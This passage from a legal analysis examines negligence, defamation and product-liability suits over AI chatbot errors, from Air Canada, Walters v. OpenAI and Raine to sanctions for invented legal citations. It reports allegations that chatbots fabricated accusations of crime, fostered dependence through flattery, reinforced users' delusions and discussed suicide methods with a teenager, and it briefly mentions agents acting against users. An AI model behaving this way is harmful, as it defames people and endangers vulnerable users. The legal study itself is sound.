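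According to that account, common measures were enough for two reasons. Chinese regulations require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but do not require every answer to be correct. Users also ask such an application so many unpredictable questions, in every field, that the court thought it technically unrealistic to expect the company to verify each answer. The standard would be higher for services in health care, psychological counseling or emotional companionship.

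This is a sensible reason not to require a check on every answer, but a less convincing reason to require only what competitors do, since the whole industry may be lax. The court did not need to pursue the point because Liang's claim failed anyway. He offered no evidence that he had missed an application or incurred extra costs, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply.

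Neither side appealed the December 2025 judgment. It comes from a single trial court, and the full text was not public when King & Wood Mallesons wrote about it, so lawyers were working from the court's own summary. Cheng still expects it to be a valuable reference for Chinese courts. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* quotes his view that courts should also consider how the content could affect users' rights, which would allow a stricter result where a wrong answer can do more damage.

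### ChatGPT and the radio host

*Walters v. OpenAI* was a defamation case, but the court had to rule on care because in the United States a private person who sues over a false and damaging statement must show that the publisher was at least negligent. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organization. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things and had seen OpenAI's warnings, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Judge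 Tracie Cason at first let Walters's defamation case against OpenAI go ahead without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, after the parties had exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, the ABA Journal reports. Cason answered, in a passage quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, a developer operating a model like ChatGPT would be strictly liable for every error, however much care it took. To prove negligence, Walters had to show what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used and that OpenAI had fallen short of them, but he had no evidence of either. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to avoid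 such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut him.

Cason was right that releasing an imperfect model is not automatically negligent. But Hand's formula applies to a specific further precaution, and a better-prepared plaintiff would have proposed one, such as having ChatGPT withhold an accusation of crime against a named person unless it could cite a source. An expert could then have testified about how many false accusations this would stop and how many useful answers it would block. Nobody made that argument to Cason, who also measured OpenAI against the skill that members of its profession normally exercise. That standard gives more weight to existing practice than ordinary reasonable care does. Goldman remarks that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets its own industry standard and so will probably always meet it.

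The claim would have failed even if OpenAI had been careless, because Cason also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Goldman considers the case so weak that it offers only limited lessons about hallucinations. The ruling is also one trial judge's order, so it binds no other court.

### Why Air Canada lost and the Hangzhou company won

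The most important difference is what the two chatbots were wrong about. Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own refund policy. The airline had written the policy, nobody else could state it with more authority, and only a limited number of questions could arise about it. The Hangzhou application was wrong about somebody else's campuses, and its users could have asked about anything. A company can check a few dozen answers about its own rules before launch and again whenever the rules change, but it can't check in advance what a model will generate about every institution in the country.

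This also affects whether relying on the answer is reasonable. People consult a company's website because the company knows its own terms, and Moffatt had no reason to suspect the answer. A senior judge of the Hangzhou court, writing in the Zhejiang newspaper, described generative AI as an aid for drafting and looking things up, and warned the public not to treat it as an authority. Liang did not treat it as one, since he disputed the answer in the same conversation and found the right information himself. Moffatt relied on the answer when buying two tickets.

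The two companies also offered very different evidence. The Hangzhou company could show its notices and technical measures, while Air Canada gave the tribunal nothing about its chatbot and, as Sookman notes, does not appear to have relied on any disclaimer. Moffatt could also prove the exact amount of the loss, and that difference alone would have been enough to produce different results.

The pharmacy from the earlier example is much closer to Air Canada. If its chatbot misstates its refund policy, the cases are nearly identical. Drug interactions aren't the pharmacy's own policy, but they are a bounded subject with established reference works, and customers ask a pharmacy about them because they expect it to know. The Hangzhou court's higher standard for health care also supports treating the pharmacy like Air Canada.

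A court in Munich has since treated a much wider range of statements as the company's own. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, wrongly linked two publishing companies to fraud. The underlying warning notice concerned a different company (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Google argued that it was only passing on other people's content. European law protects search engines from liability for such content until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the court disagreed because the summaries combined several sources into an independent answer with a structure none of the sources had. *Nobody needs AI to search the Internet* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the ruling is preliminary and that Google plans to appeal. If the ruling stands, German courts may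 give less weight to whether a false statement concerns the company's own business, at least when the statement damages someone's reputation.

### What a disclaimer can do

In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings supported the finding that the output did not state facts, and they were also evidence that the company had been careful. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the terms of service, which warned users that output "may not always be accurate" and required them to evaluate it themselves. AEI argues that the ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' flaws. Goldman argues that if such disclaimers can defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing one over a chatbot's output.

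James Keene, a former FBI operative, sued Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews. In January 2026, Google argued in its defense that ordinary users would not believe these summaries conveyed facts, because they come with disclaimers (Law360's *Google* (2026) reports the brief). According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September. Keene's amended complaint alleges that the summaries still wrongly described him as a convicted criminal late that month.

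The fullest judicial discussion is in the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products generated 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape. Google sought an early dismissal, relying on *Walters* and its own disclaimers. Judge Meghan Adams refused because she did not know what the disclaimers said, whether they were prominent, or whether the people who looked up Starbuck had seen them. In *Walters*, the court had evidence that the single reader knew how the tool behaved and had read the warnings. Adams also noted that Delaware law does not require proof that the reader believed the statement, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, a Georgia case.

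Starbuck also alleges that two letters of complaint reached Google's legal department in the weeks before the statements at issue, and that he had publicly raised similar errors since 2023. Walters, by contrast, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl's output would probably be false. Adams decided only whether Starbuck's claim was conceivable, which is a very low bar. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she was even willing, for now, to consider the chatbot's statement that Google had engineered a bias against him. As a public figure, Starbuck will still have to prove actual malice.

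Prior notice should matter even more in an ordinary negligence claim, where carelessness is enough. Before any complaint, the company may know little more than what a general warning tells users, which is that some answers will be wrong. Once someone reports a particular falsehood, the company knows which answer is wrong and whom it hurts. The relevant precaution is then to correct or block that one error, which is usually far cheaper than making the whole model more accurate, and a general warning is a poor substitute for doing so.

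Disclaimers also reach only the user, so a business that loses customers over a false answer could not have heeded them. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, calls it an open question whether, as people come to trust AI and use it in everyday and professional decisions, courts will keep giving disclaimers the same weight. In Britain, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using a contract term or notice to exclude liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. In such cases, a warning can still count as a precaution or make a customer's reliance less reasonable.

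The Hangzhou court's requirement of an immediate warning where important interests are at stake is the most practical guidance these cases offer the pharmacy. A line on the welcome page saying that AI makes mistakes would do little for a customer who has just read that two drugs are safe together. A prompt beside that answer to call the pharmacist before taking the drugs together might change what she does.

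### The suits over lost business and medical advice

Unlike Liang and Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, can point to lost business. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that the company sued Google for defamation in March 2025, after customers canceled contracts. They had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that the company's executives tried to correct the results with Google's own tools and failed. Wolf River will need to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private business and not a public figure. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, written after the Munich ruling, still describes Wolf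 River's claims as allegations.

In May 2026 the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student, sued OpenAI over his overdose. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day of the overdose.

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI two months later. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT sent him several hundred messages of inaccurate, personalized medical advice. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, the complaint alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT diagnosed his symptoms as dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the chatbot told him to stay at home, rest in a recliner, and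 seek professional help only after eight to ten more episodes. He then nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* reports that OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor. The argument resembles the one that succeeded in *Walters*, but the facts are much less favorable to OpenAI. Riehl disbelieved a single answer within 90 minutes, whereas Winters says he trusted the chatbot for months while it discussed his own symptoms. Winters can also name a precaution, directing users who describe worsening symptoms to a doctor. A court following the Hangzhou approach would have to decide whether an all-purpose assistant that gives this kind of advice is still a general service or has become a health care service, which must meet a higher standard. OpenAI's strongest defense may be causation,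 because Winters will have to prove that he would otherwise have gone to a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

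## What care is owed to vulnerable users and to people they may harm?

Scott Winters and Samuel Nelson's family blame ChatGPT for bad medical advice. Other plaintiffs blame chatbots for conversations that went on for weeks or months while a user became suicidal, delusional or violent. Some of these plaintiffs never used the chatbot and are suing because a user killed their relative or threatened them. Almost everything the public knows about the conversations comes from the plaintiffs' complaints, which quote the worst passages. As of early December 2026, no American court appeared to have found after a trial that a chatbot company's carelessness caused a suicide or a killing.

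### The duty to a user

The most important ruling so far is again *Garcia*, in which Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Character Technologies argued that she had not identified any legal duty it owed (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). In Florida, anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty of care to the people inside it. Judge Conway held that Garcia's allegations met this test. She wrote that the defendants had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app to the public (quoted in Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Garcia had also made many allegations that they knew of the danger.

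On this reasoning, the duty comes from the company's decision to release the app, so Garcia did not have to show that Character Technologies had taken charge of her son the way a hospital takes charge of a patient. But Judge Conway assumed the allegations were true and did not decide which precautions reasonable care required. She also dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The case settled in January 2026, before Garcia had to prove her allegations.

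Most of the later suits are in California, which has a precedent less favorable to plaintiffs. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counseled him. California's Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot is no more a therapist than a pastor is. The plaintiffs would reply that the pastors at worst failed to prevent a death, whereas they allege that ChatGPT encouraged several. The outcome may therefore depend on whether a court thinks the company merely failed to prevent the danger or helped create it.

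### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (3 February 2026), Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Coordination puts suits from several counties before one judge, who manages their shared evidence and legal arguments, but each plaintiff keeps a separate claim.

Eight of the twelve cases appear in the plaintiffs' original petition, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* reasonably describes as partisan. Five concern deaths, including those of a 16-year-old and a 17-year-old. In the other three, the plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions. The plaintiffs in all eight blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. They allege that OpenAI designed it to make users dependent through its memory of personal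 details, humanlike manner, flattery and constant availability.

Four of the families also plead negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can itself establish carelessness. They rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The law does not attribute intentions to a model, so the families would probably have to show that people at OpenAI acted deliberately, which is much harder than showing that they were careless.

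Judge Murphy's order also suspended challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the coordinated cases. As of early December, there appeared to be no trial date, no decision on OpenAI's duty, and no ruling on a demurrer, the motion in which a defendant argues that a complaint fails even if every allegation is true. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the coordinated cases, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

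### The precautions in *Raine*

The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI* give the clearest list of precautions, which they say a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI did not. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger and offered to draft a suicide note.

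| Precaution | What the Raines allege | What OpenAI could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Ending dangerous conversations | ChatGPT used to refuse to discuss self-harm, and OpenAI still blocks requests that infringe copyright | Whether a refusal would have protected Adam or left him more isolated |
| Escalation to a person | OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened or told his parents | How many flags are false alarms, and how far users' privacy should yield |
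| Age checks and parental controls | OpenAI did not verify ages, and announced parental controls only after the suit | Whether age checks work, and their cost to the privacy of adults |
| Testing before release | OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of a competitor | Whether longer testing would have revealed this danger |

The Raines want a court order as well as damages. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the order they seek would require age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm.

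Age checks and human review are easier to defend than changes to the model itself. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit the usual search for a safer design, because nobody programs a particular answer. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. This is an obstacle for a plaintiff who proposes a better-behaved model, but much less of one for a plaintiff who proposes an age check or a human reviewer, because both work outside the model and an expert can assess them without explaining any of its outputs.

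The flagged messages need more careful interpretation. According to the Raines, OpenAI's detection software is up to 99.8% accurate. But suppose that one message in 1,000 concerns self-harm and that the software misjudges 0.2% of messages, whether or not they concern self-harm. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 998 and wrongly flag 1,998, so two flags in three would be false alarms, and OpenAI could not sensibly alert a parent each time. But an account with 377 flags is far stronger evidence of danger than an account with one, and a company could send only the most heavily flagged accounts to human reviewers. The Raines also say that the software had more than 90% confidence in 23 of Adam's flags.

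Their best point, if they can prove it, is that OpenAI removed a safeguard it already had. They allege that five days before launching GPT-4o it replaced the refusal rule with an instruction to let users feel heard and never "change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content. A company can hardly call a precaution unworkable after using it for years. (Elsewhere in the complaint the refusal rule ends in February 2025. The date matters, because Adam did not become a regular user until September 2024.)

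This does not prove that a flat refusal is the best response to a suicidal user. In September 2025, a group of clinicians proposed to OpenAI that ChatGPT instead immediately state that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A jury could find OpenAI careless for doing neither. OpenAI's new parental controls may also become evidence. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but not to prove strict product liability, which the Raines also plead.

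### When the victim never used the chatbot

American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. Two California decisions illustrate the main exceptions. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing after him forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the danger. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The same court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

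The suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University uses both ideas. Vandana Joshi sued in federal court in May 2026 on behalf of the estate of Tiru Chabba, who was killed in the shooting. According to Rinkerman's summary of the complaint, Joshi alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the accused gunman's delusions, gave him information about weapons and told him when the campus would be busiest. She also alleges that OpenAI had no adequate way to refer a conversation about imminent violence to a person who could alert the police.

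One of Joshi's claims is negligent entrustment, which makes people liable for handing something dangerous to a person unfit to use it, such as a car to a drunk friend. She argues that OpenAI could have suspended the man's account but left him with access. This claim normally requires proof that the supplier knew or should have known that the particular user was unfit. It will be weak if he seemed like any other user, and much stronger if his messages had already revealed a plan.

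OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The first argument is partly factual, and a judge will be reluctant to settle it before seeing the account's history. The second is a question of law and is stronger. A therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to judge which threats are serious. If a court gave OpenAI a therapist's duty toward hundreds of millions of users, the company might report many harmless people to the police. But *Tarasoff* does not settle Joshi's other allegation, that ChatGPT itself helped with the planning, and the radio station is a better comparison for that claim.

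The Soelberg cases separate the duty to a user from the duty to a victim unusually clearly. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother in Connecticut and then himself. Her heirs sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the "paranoid delusions" they say ChatGPT intensified (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*). Her estate's case is among the twelve in San Francisco, and his estate has sued separately in federal court over the same conversations.

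The mother's estate has to establish that OpenAI owed a duty to someone who never opened the app, but OpenAI cannot accuse her of misusing it or ignoring its warnings. The son's estate can argue duty more easily, but the rest of its case is harder because he committed the killing himself. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's case in state court. Courthouse News reports that he refused on 13 April, citing "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve the federal one. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), one reason was the difference between claims about violence to others and claims about suicide. Judge Seeborg did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to the mother or the son.

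### What changes when the company knows

The same day, a state judge in San Francisco acted on a much more specific danger. A woman suing anonymously said that ChatGPT had fueled her former boyfriend's delusions about her, generated false clinical reports that portrayed her as dangerous, and encouraged him to send her death threats. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs.

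A temporary restraining order is an emergency measure and does not establish that OpenAI was negligent. OpenAI had already suspended the account on 8 April, the day it said it first learned of the situation, so the order required almost nothing more of it. The woman disputes that date. She alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated the account in August 2025 over "Mass Casualty Weapons", and that a human reviewer restored it the next day although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting. She also says that OpenAI did nothing when she submitted a notice of abuse.

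If she proves this, her case will be far stronger than one based on the general risks of chatbots. OpenAI knows that some of its users are dangerous or suicidal. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talk to ChatGPT about suicide and go on to kill themselves. That figure shows that the problem is foreseeable, but not that ChatGPT caused the deaths or which users are at risk. The Los Angeles Times put the number of weekly users at 700 million in 2025, so having staff look at just one account in 10,000 would mean 70,000 reviews a week. Once a victim names the account, a single review may be enough. In Learned Hand's terms, the probability of harm is then much higher, and the burden of the precaution is only a few minutes of someone's time.

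Whether an automated flag counts as knowledge is unsettled. Negligence law covers what a company should have known as well as what it knew, so even if nobody at OpenAI read Adam Raine's 377 flags, there is still the question of what the company should have known. A company that builds software to detect danger needs a good reason for ignoring repeated detections. The sensible test is whether it had a reasonable system for deciding which flags a person should see. Counting only what employees had read would reward companies for not looking, and treating every flag as full knowledge would discourage them from building detectors.

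Deployers that build on another firm's model face the same problem on a smaller scale. A pharmacy that uses such a model cannot retrain it, but it can read its customers' conversations with it. If a customer writes about taking an overdose, the pharmacy will struggle to argue that only the developer could have noticed.

### Causation, misuse and choice

OpenAI's main defense against the Raines' claims is that ChatGPT did not cause their son's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Judges traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions for hospitals and jails that had the person in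 their charge, and for defendants who had driven the person to an uncontrollable impulse.

This defense is serious because many suicidal people talk to chatbots, and some would have died whatever the chatbot told them. The Raines must prove that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, though not the only cause. They can do that more easily by arguing that ChatGPT should have refused or that someone should have called his parents than by arguing for longer testing before release, because they can explain how a refusal or a call might have interrupted events in the last weeks. The same facts also weaken OpenAI's claim that it took reasonable care. More than 100 referrals suggest that the system detected the danger each time, and a user's history of suicidal thoughts makes harm easier to foresee.

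OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of the platform led to his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). Misuse is a weak defense when the company should have expected it, and it is predictable that a distressed teenager would confide in a chatbot. The defense is stronger when the user is older or tried harder to get around the safeguards. An adult who disguises a plan for violence as research for a novel has done much more to cause the result than a child who describes his feelings honestly. In many states, a jury can account for these differences by dividing fault instead of rejecting the claim outright.

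Adults can also object to the precautions. A person who wants to talk about grief or a past suicide attempt may value a chatbot that does not immediately end the conversation. Altman has defended looser restrictions for adults, arguing that strict ones made ChatGPT less useful to people with no mental health problems. This loss of usefulness should count in deciding what care is reasonable, and it is a stronger reason against banning the whole subject than against checking ages or reviewing one alarming account.

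### Protected speech and Section 230

In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment bars negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. It cited dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games. AEI thinks the weight of precedent favors the company.

Judge Conway accepted part of the argument and let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Eric Goldman's blog points out that she said in the order's heading only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", so Courthouse News went too far in reporting a ruling that language models are not speech. In July 2025 she refused to let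 the defendants appeal early, and the settlement then ended any chance of an appellate ruling in the case.

FIRE, a free-speech organization, argued in a brief that her decision breaks with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. It has a point, because people read generated text for the same reasons they read other text, and a government that could freely punish a company for a chatbot's political opinions would be restricting what its users may read. Even so, treating the output as speech would not defeat every claim. The radio station in *Weirum* also invoked the First Amendment, and lost. The defense is strongest against a plaintiff who objects to an idea the chatbot expressed, and much less relevant to whether a company tested its product or acted on a victim's report.

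Section 230 is likely to protect chatbot companies less than sites that host other people's posts. It covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone who helped create it, even in part, counts as a provider. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model, so OpenAI would struggle to attribute them to someone else. It could have a stronger defense where a reply only repeats a web page. Joshi's lawyers tried to rebut the Section 230 defense in their complaint, before OpenAI could raise it. National Law Review also expects AI companies to use this defense, and notes that plaintiffs increasingly focus on design features to avoid it.

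### Suing over the safety claims

State governments have avoided some of these difficulties. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under common law and the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful.

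The states' suits cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice mainly as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false. The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using flattery and imitated emotion to keep people talking. Some suits include allegations about AI agents that act against their users' intentions.

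On the deception claims, a state has to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead consumers, although the details vary from state to state. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that OpenAI owed a duty to a particular victim. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it does not protect misleading commercial claims. OpenAI can still argue that its statements were true, or were too vague for anyone to rely on.

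The theory is limited as a way to make chatbots safer because a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. OpenAI could stop describing ChatGPT as safe for teenagers without changing how ChatGPT responds to them. Claims of unfair, rather than deceptive, practices can cover the conduct itself, as can the new statutes on companion chatbots. An ordinary deployer, such as a pharmacy, that advertises its chatbot as "safe for the whole family" has made a factual claim that a state may ask it to support, even if no customer has been hurt.

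## What must professionals check before they rely on a model?

A patient or client seldom sees the model her doctor or lawyer consulted. She relies on the professional, so if the work is bad, she usually sues the professional for malpractice, which is negligence in professional work. She has to prove the same four elements as the pharmacy's customer, but courts judge breach differently.

### The professional standard

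In a malpractice case, the profession's accepted practice largely sets the standard of care, and expert witnesses from the profession tell the court what that practice is. Such deference is unusual. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may decide that a whole trade has been careless. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive in technology cases.

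The English test for professional negligence comes from two medical cases, which Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* applies to AI. Under *Bolam* (1957), a professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1998) added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis, so a judge can reject a practice that its defenders cannot justify.

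American states vary in how far they defer to a profession's own standards, and a few courts have rejected those standards outright. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma because the disease is rare at that age. Washington's Supreme Court still held the plaintiff's ophthalmologists negligent, because the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless and could have saved her sight. A plaintiff also doesn't need an expert if the mistake is obvious to any juror, such as an operation on the wrong leg.

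The usual reasons for deferring to doctors do not obviously apply to software firms. Doctors must train for years and pass examinations, they can lose their licenses, and they share settled practices that an expert can describe. Programmers need no license, and their methods may change before any consensus forms. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey refused to recognize a tort of "computer malpractice", reasoning that technical complexity does not by itself create greater responsibility. Choi proposes extending the professional standard to AI work on which experts disagree, but that would be new law. When Judge Cason judged OpenAI in *Walters* by the skill its profession normally exercises, she therefore gave the company much of the protection professionals receive, without the training and licensing requirements they must meet.

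### Invented citations, from *Mata* to Nebraska

Lawyers have the most developed rules on checking a model's work, because judges see their mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline in New York, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked for the decisions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000 in June 2023. He found bad faith, based partly on "false and misleading statements to the Court", according to Vaquill AI, a legal data company. The lawyers might have avoided a fine if they had admitted the error at once.

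England's High Court heard two such cases together in *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025). In the first, a barrister for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor filed research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of its 45 authorities were fictitious. The court held that a lawyer must check AI research against authoritative sources, just as she must check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search. According to Irwin Mitchell, it also called for "practical and effective measures" from the profession's leaders and regulators.

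The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) wrote his own drafts and asked ChatGPT to improve them. He did not read the result before filing, and 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. A California appeals court fined him $10,000 and ruled that no filing should contain a citation, from any source, that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". The court refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

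Judges have since ruled out two likely excuses. One is that the lawyer used a specialist product. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a research tool sold to law firms, and the Sixth Circuit said the risk remains even when a trusted legal provider sponsors the tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of such tools at 17% to 33%. Newer versions may well do better. The other excuse is that no AI was involved. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. A lawyer who had cited two fictitious cases denied using generative AI to write that part of her brief and could not explain where they came from. The court did not need to resolve this, because lawyers must verify their authorities either way. It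 removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for possible discipline.

### How common the problem is

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had found 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and does not consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts. However, his database covers only filings whose problems a court noticed and discussed.

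Few of the American entries record a lawyer being disciplined. In October, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction. Among those with a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. For England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems (cited in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

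Errors that are harder to spot may remain after the invented cases disappear. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who cited real decisions but attributed invented quotations to them. After learning of the error, he removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the decisions. A program that confirms whether a case exists would not have caught any of these errors.

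### The rule on verification and supervision

Under the rule that has emerged, whoever signs a filing must open every source it cites and confirm that the source exists and supports the point. This duty applies regardless of which tool was used or who first used it. A lawyer who discovers an error must tell the court and the other side immediately. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, and it suggested that an earlier admission and apology might have reduced the sanctions.

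The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI, and says that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. Such policies can protect a firm from being penalized along with a lawyer who ignores them. Brinsa's lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not penalize the firm.

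None of these decisions is a negligence judgment. A sanction punishes a lawyer for misleading or burdening the court, and a judge can impose one even if the client lost nothing. A client who sues for malpractice must prove that careful work would have produced a better result, which usually means trying the original case again inside the new one. Roberto Mata would have struggled to prove this, because Judge Castel also dismissed his injury claim because it was filed too late. A client has a more promising claim if the sanction itself ends the case. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case over false citations.

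In malpractice suits, an expert can still cite the decisions to show what competent lawyers do. Jurors may be able to recognize without an expert that a lawyer made a mistake by citing a nonexistent case.

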